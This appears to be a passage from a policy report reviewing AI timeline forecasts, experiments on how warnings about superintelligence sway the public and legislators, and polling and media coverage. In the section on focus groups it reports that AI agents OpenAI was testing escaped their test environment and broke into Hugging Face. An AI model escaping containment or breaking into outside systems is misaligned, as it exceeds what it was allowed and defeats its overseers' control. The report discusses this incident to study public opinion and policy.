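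Developments over the rest of 2025 gave some reason to expect later dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. It had not, and he concluded that progress was faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. By about the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a milestone less demanding than AGI was late 2029.

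| Forecast published | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians later |
| About the start of 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its software engineers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI worth more to a company than the best human researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
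| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly but changed their method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had been extrapolating METR's measurements of task length to the point where tasks were long enough to imply full automation of coding. They now admitted that nobody knew how long the tasks had to be, or whether any finite length would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate that trend.

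METR's report on Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast as before, surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred from it that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance below 4% of a speed-up that large by November. They now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

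They checked the first date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, while extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these results is less impressive than it appears, because several of the methods start from the same evidence about Anthropic, which is also disputed. METR attributed 80% of a doubling to AI, which on a multiplicative scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If AI caused only half of the speed-up, the factor would be about 1.4, and Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is less than half.

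In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and linked this early date to AI speeding up research. Agreement among forecasters should count for less if they rely on the same evidence than if they reach the same date independently.

Forecasters should revise their dates in response to evidence such as METR's findings, so revisions alone are not a reason to dismiss them. Predictable revisions are a better sign of bias. If a forecaster's date moves a year later every year, the forecaster should already have made the next revision. The AI Futures Project moved its date later and then earlier, which doesn't look like that kind of bias. The size of the changes is more worrying. The group's model gave a probability under 4% to something that happened within three months. Such unlikely events do happen occasionally, but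 the group was probably too confident in its model. Readers should expect more revisions as large as November's, in either direction.

The original scenario has held up fairly well so far. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Most of the scenario remains untested, however, because its most dramatic events are still in the future.

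### Have insiders mostly been wrong?

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the media defer too much to people who work in AI. According to the article's introduction, most of their predictions have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Ball objects to optimistic forecasts as well as apocalyptic ones. He writes that drug developers despair when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

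AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true, and the other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

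Five cases is a very small sample, and the Ledger deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Amodei's forecast looks more like a late one, at least inside AI companies, since AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. Hinton's looks more like one that never comes true, and it depended on hospitals as well as software.

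Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball about the previous 18 months. He found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while researchers, superforecasters and the public were too pessimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Both accounts can be right, because Ball judges whether predictions came true on time and Todd judges how far off they were. For planning, an error of a year is much less serious than an error of 28 years. But Todd's rule comes from a short period of unusually rapid progress, and it would have worked badly for Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

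Salvaggio gives a less cynical reason to doubt insiders than their companies' commercial interests. People rarely train for a career they think is impossible, so those who work on AGI are mostly people who already believed in it. Officials can therefore learn little from insiders' agreement with one another. Skeptics can be biased too, since researchers who have built careers on other approaches to AI have reasons to hope that large language models will disappoint. The AI Futures Project, which isn't selling a model, wants companies to pause or slow down, and short timelines make that demand more urgent. Such interests are a good reason to check a forecaster's record, but identifying them can't replace that check.

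### From capabilities to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. The tournament data therefore do not support giving extra weight to warnings of extinction from people who correctly predicted AI's progress.

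Forecasting catastrophe requires several judgements beyond the one about capabilities. Suppose two people both put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 80%. One thinks superintelligence would have a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, which gives an overall estimate of 20%. The other puts that chance at 0.15%, which gives 0.12% overall. They would make the same predictions about benchmarks for decades, and no benchmark result could show which of them was right.

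Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Such questions are more useful to a government than an average of the two estimates.

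Surveys about extinction may also attract respondents who are already worried about it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey, and about one in seven did. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the field's concern by an unknown amount.

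Ball complains that nobody asked the Anthropic engineer Evan Hubinger where he got his estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Ball thinks Hubinger had no basis for the number. Superforecasters also rely on judgement, but their numbers are useful because thousands of resolved questions have shown how far to trust them. Estimates of extinction have no such record. An official can still use one to understand how worried an expert is, but should not treat it as a measurement of the risk.

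### Planning with a range of dates

Planners who ask for a single date will usually get a median, which can mislead them. Suppose that in January 2027 a ministry assigns these invented odds to the arrival of AI that surpasses the best experts at nearly everything: 25% by the end of 2027, 20% in 2028–29, 15% in 2030–31, 20% in 2032–39, and 20% later or never. The median is in 2030. If the ministry needs three years to build an inspection agency and starts at once, the agency will be ready by the median date, in January 2030, but there is a 45% chance that it will be too late. Waiting two years to see how AI develops would raise the chance of being too late to 60%.

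On the same odds, there is a 25% chance that the systems arrive during 2027, too soon for the agency to help. For that case, the ministry needs measures that work within months, such as emergency powers already drafted and better protection against the theft of models. There is a 40% chance that the systems arrive after 2031 or never, and the agency would then have to justify its budget for years by finding ordinary faults in ordinary products.

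The ministry can also test its plans against the next forecast revision. Suppose new evidence moved ten percentage points of probability from 2027 to "later or never". The agency's chance of being ready in time would rise from 55% to 65%, so starting now would still make sense. A costly six-month halt in 2027 would be much harder to justify, because the chance of it coming at the right time would fall from 25% to 15%. A government should be slow to adopt any expensive measure that a revision of that size would reverse, since the AI Futures Project made a bigger one in less than three months.

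As well as estimating dates, a ministry has to judge whether a particular licence or treaty would reduce the danger. That requires a conditional forecast, which compares what would happen with the measure and without it. AI may soon produce such forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to conditional ones. A ministry could start finding out by asking people and AI systems what each proposed measure would change within a year, then scoring their forecasts against what happens.

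## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

A forecast of superintelligence can affect policy only if it changes what people believe or what they want from government. Critics fear warnings of extinction make people care less about the harms AI already causes, while campaigners hope the warnings make people demand action. Researchers have tested both ideas, almost entirely on members of the public, and several of the studies had no comparison group.

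### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction argument. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose hypotheses afterwards to suit the results.

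In each study, one group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

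Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. Study 1 measured only AI's capability to bring about each outcome. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so a person who thought a disaster possible but improbable had no clear way to answer. Study 2 asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

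The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings. The numbers in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
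| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment for multiple testing, three or four would probably have met that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

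The warnings made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harms, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable of causing them. Participants started out much more worried about immediate harms than about a catastrophe. In Study 3, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms were more likely to happen.

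One result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The p-value was below 0.01 before adjustment but 0.051 after it, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3 repeated the question with more people, and the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher. That range is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as Study 2's, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

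Study 3 deserves more weight because each participant rated every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Even so, a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. The paper's title says that the warnings "do not distract", which is a little too strong. The results section reports only that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

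The control group in these experiments had also lived through 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen similar ones. Years of such coverage might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing it.

A more basic limitation is that rating scales don't force participants to choose between risks. Someone can give both extinction and biased software an eight, while a committee has limited time to divide between the two. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank risks, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. That test is good evidence against the claim that warnings make the public stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about how legislators divide their time.

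### Wording and content

Some critics blame the way people write about AI as well as what they predict; Mueller, for instance, objects to attributing human motives to software. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' views. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half got a version that described AI in human terms, such as a remark that nobody understands how models "think", and half got a version that referred to "mechanisms" instead. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured.

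Another 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from published articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that safety testing works. Their views did not clearly change on whether people might lose control of AI, which is a central fear behind warnings about superintelligence.

The result about society is firmer than the one about safety testing because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after to avoid repetition, so part of the change might come from the questions. They could have checked this by comparing the change with the changes in the other four groups, but they tested only whether it differed from zero.

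If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it could affect policy. Both the *AI 2027* team and the normal technology team want independent auditors to test models. A reader who concludes that tests don't work might stop supporting such audits or might demand much stricter ones, and the survey did not measure which.

### Does an earlier date make people want action?

Campaigners often stress how little time is left. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a closer arrival date for advanced AI makes people more worried or more willing to support new policies. In March 2024 they ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Participants read a text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The text said this AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no timeline.

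According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

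Only the 2060 forecast, on its own, significantly raised worry about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but the study did not test how credible people found each forecast, so this explanation is a guess. Scepticism about the 2026 date was reasonable, at least about jobs, since US unemployment was still low that spring.

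The experiment was about unemployment, and warnings of extinction might work differently. People who expect to lose their jobs can retrain or save money, but nobody can prepare privately for extinction, so fear of it might turn more readily into support for government action. But unemployment and the policies in the survey were already familiar to people. If they don't change their minds about retraining when they hear that AI will soon take their jobs, campaigners should not assume that a date alone will win support for a treaty on superintelligence.

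### Choosing messages for a campaign

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act. They work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, and they want governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

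In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

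The method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them important, but it can't show how much any message would achieve. If the best message would persuade 12% of people to write to their representative and the worst 10%, the test would still rank them first and last, although a campaign could use either. The ranking would be the same if the figures were 1.2% and 1%, but then neither message would be much use.

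Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to the middle of the scale. Wording may also have lowered the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

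They explain the poor result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating to dangers outside their own experience. Each explanation is plausible, but the message test didn't examine any of them. Their focus groups also complicate the case for talking about jobs, because people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

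Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should use everyday concerns to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Soares rejects a similar strategy. The message test can't settle this disagreement because it measured which arguments people found compelling, whereas Soares is concerned with what kind of law an argument would lead to.

### Before and after a talk

Soares has tested his own approach on an audience. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

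The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People were told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so neither figure is a forecast of what will happen if governments act.

The 20-point change in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median jumped from 50% to 70% when it moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

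The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it started, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The before-and-after comparison also leaves out half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty completed only the first survey, and if people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave without answering again, the results overstate its effect.

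There was also no control group that took the survey twice without hearing Soares, and none that heard a talk arguing the opposite. Some people may have given a higher number because the speaker they had just heard plainly hoped for one. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are too small to establish much. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how well informed people felt. Still, the result is plausible, because an argument is likely to have most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

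Studies that ask people directly whether they have changed their minds can give even more impressive results. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, but someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. Slate Star Codex's earlier *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reported that readers' average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale after they read persuasive essays, most of them to the end.

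### Stories about the future

Stories might persuade people who ignore probabilities. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future. The system asks users about their circumstances, invents the beginning of a scenario to match, and suggests phrases as they write.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system on two subjects that most people seldom think about. In an experiment with 1,007 people, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In another, with 894 people, participants imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same broad subject and people who used the system to write about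 something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 means the average person who wrote a personal story scored higher than about 69% of the comparison group.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Compared with an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
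| Satellite attacks: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attacks: support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

In both experiments, writing a story made the problem feel closer to people's own lives, by almost the same amount. But it substantially increased support for policy only in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding is more polarising. They had also changed their measure of support from two questions to seven sliders, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

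Neither subject was AI, so it isn't obvious which result is the better guide to superintelligence. Few people have firm opinions about how to control a superintelligent machine, which makes the subject more like satellites. But once a president calls the danger a hoax and his opponents campaign on it, superintelligence becomes more like science funding. Delayed appointments also already happen to people, whereas anyone writing a story about superintelligence has to invent most of the details and may get them wrong.

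Experiments that use AI scenarios have so far been very small. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel connected to LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. With about 21 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only very large effects.

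### When a warning comes true

Most of the experiments described so far took place before the summer of 2026, when events made some of the warnings easier to believe. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, one in late July, before the full story was public, and one in August.

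In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the appeal to the executives' views with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the first groups had regarded as conjecture seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives in the second round.

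The two scripts also differed in other ways. For example, the second acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it said that AI was dehumanising people, whereas the first said it was making them dumber. Focus groups are also small, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the scripts. The break-in was probably the most important change, but the study can't isolate its effect.

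If the result holds more widely, older experiments may understate how people would respond to a warning now. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about a danger in 2024, when there had been no comparable incident. A real incident could also mislead people, because one break-in during a test is weak evidence about the probability of extinction. But it can correct the belief that AI agents never do such things.

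Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included federal testing, incident reporting and stronger export controls on chips. Campaigners for these measures may not need to convince the public that superintelligence is coming. Fear of catastrophe is likely to matter more to support for a ban on superintelligence or a halt to AI development, neither of which was among the six policies.

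### Legislators and their staff

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns legislators or their staff to receive a warning about superintelligence. This is the most serious gap in the evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely decide policy when the public doesn't care much about an issue, and that survey respondents still rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. A warning could therefore have little effect on voters and still change a law by convincing a few committee chairs.

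The closest experiment on AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

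Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the background email, and expert information increased it by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had responded to the background email, 13.4% would have responded to the stories. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. A later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), gives examples of the stories, including one about growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

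This result is mildly encouraging for people who want attention for present harms, because a wrongful arrest could interest a legislator as much as a race with China. But none of the emails was about superintelligence. Each office also received only one email, so nobody had to choose between subjects, and signing up for a webinar takes far less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

Who delivers a message may matter as much as its content. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave legislators expert policy information. The paper found no evidence that this changed the legislators' public positions, whereas the same information from a legislative staffer did change them. The experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that an executive's warning might influence legislators less than a memo from their own staff. If so, critics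 worried about industry influence should look at who briefs the staff as well as who testifies at hearings.

Newcomers to a subject also seem easier to interest or persuade. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found generally larger effects among people who knew little about an issue. The Harvard audience showed the same pattern. A legislator's first briefing on AI may therefore matter more than later ones. Many national security officials are no longer newcomers. Most respondents to a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* already expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

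Researchers could test the distraction argument directly and fairly cheaply. They could randomly assign legislative staff to read a briefing on superintelligence, faulty benefit software, both or neither, and then ask them to divide six committee hearings among a list of AI topics. If staff who read only about superintelligence gave fewer hearings to benefit software than staff who read about neither, that would be evidence of the trade-off critics describe. Repeating the exercise three months later would show whether the effect lasted, and checking the committees' calendars would show whether it extended to actual hearings.

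## What officials, newspapers and funders attend to

Legislatures, newspapers and foundations have to divide limited time, space or money, unlike people rating risks in a survey. If talk of superintelligence takes attention from present harms, the effect should appear in their bills, articles and grants. It is hard to detect, though, because AI became a much bigger subject after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and nearly every AI topic drew more attention at once.

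### Officials and legislators

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall impact up to 2100. They were evenly split in 2022, but in 2023, 55% expected it to be negative and 22% positive.

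These officials still cared about familiar harms. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. The policy they favoured most was stricter data privacy, with 80% support, and 52% wanted audits of hiring software for bias. These figures combine both years, so they can't show whether concern about any one harm rose or fell. Most of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

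Legislation is better evidence of priorities than opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite counts of AI bills in Congress, which rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. Many of the new state laws dealt with a single current use of AI, such as policing, consumer profiling or deepfakes in political advertising. The warnings of extinction that first became front-page news that year didn't stop legislators from doing more about present harms than ever before, though they might have done even more without the warnings.

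Surveys of national legislators are scarce. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The survey is more than three years old, and MPs' optimism is weak evidence of which risks they had in mind.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveys people closer to American national security policy, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The survey was small, with 111 respondents, and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. If the respondents are right about their own field, the race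 for leadership is crowding out concern about catastrophe. Critics who want more attention for surveillance or biased software may therefore be competing mainly with the framing of superintelligence as a race.

By September 2026, warnings about AI were reaching Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the reaction after Anthropic insiders said that AI could end humanity, and quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". In Britain, interest grew more slowly, with help from campaigners. ControlAI, a group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 to brief them on the risk of extinction. By May 2026 it reported that 125 of them had signed its statement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70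 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence, and that the government declined.

A parliamentarian can sign a letter in a few minutes and spend the rest of the week on benefit fraud or facial recognition. Signatures therefore show that a subject has become respectable, but they are weak evidence that it has displaced another. How parliamentarians divide committee hearings and drafting time between subjects would be stronger evidence.

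### What pollsters ask

Voters' apparent priorities depend on what pollsters ask them about. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of American adults, one of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both. The centre asked what effect AI would have over ten years on seven areas of life in the first survey and six others in the second.

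Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected harm from AI and 6% expected benefit. The figures were 61% and 11% for children's safety online, and 58% and 12% for jobs. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected benefit than harm. In the summer, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

None of the 13 areas was human extinction or loss of control over AI. Respondents had no chance to mention superintelligence, so the results are not evidence that Americans worry about privacy and jobs instead. The one large change between the surveys was in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Views on regulation and on AI's overall impact barely moved.

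The AI Policy Institute did ask about control when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Statements like these tend to attract agreement, partly because some people agree with most of what a pollster reads to them, and partly because few people want a dangerous machine that nobody can turn off.

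The institute's forced choices are more informative, because they show how much the answer depends on the alternative:

| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Allow them without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
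| The same | Allow them with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42 points when voters could choose safety standards instead. This helps explain why polls on a ban seem to conflict. Three months later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the bill to ban superintelligence. A person can prefer that bill over current law and still prefer standards to a ban. Politicians can therefore claim a mandate for either policy by quoting only the figure that supports it.

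The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but its report reads as a case for binding oversight. The institute also surveyed people who had signed up for online panels, whereas the Annenberg centre used a panel based on random sampling. The answers still have some value, and the institute published the exact wording of its questions, so readers can see how much it matters.

Later polls suggest that fear of catastrophe had become common by the autumn. In mid-September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both reported that most Americans saw such a danger. The headlines differ, though, since someone can see a risk without fearing it. In October, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026),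 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought both the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly.

Voters' support for doing more about AI's risks in general doesn't show which risks they would put first. Neither the Annenberg surveys nor the AI Policy Institute's report required people to choose between priorities such as inspectors for hiring software and inspectors for frontier models.

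### News and opinion pages

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. If the sentence described a warning, for example, the software also labelled who gave the warning and what it was about.

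After ChatGPT's release, the average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles with such language therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was helping against a danger or played no clear part in it.

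The increase came mainly from specific uses of AI, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. That category combines warnings about superintelligence with general unease, so it can't show how common those warnings were. Coverage of present harms and of vaguer threats grew together. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it mostly reflects the effect of ChatGPT and the pause letter.

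A subject can get more coverage while its share of the coverage falls. Ryazanov and colleagues also counted sentences that gave AI a human role such as thinking or speaking. The number rose from 190 to 1,011, but the share fell from 3.22% to 2.33% because other kinds of sentence increased faster. If the same thing happened to articles about biased software, a critic of superintelligence framing could correctly cite the falling share, and a defender the rising number. The share probably matters more to a reader who looks at only a few AI stories a week, and the number to a journalist investigating a welfare agency.

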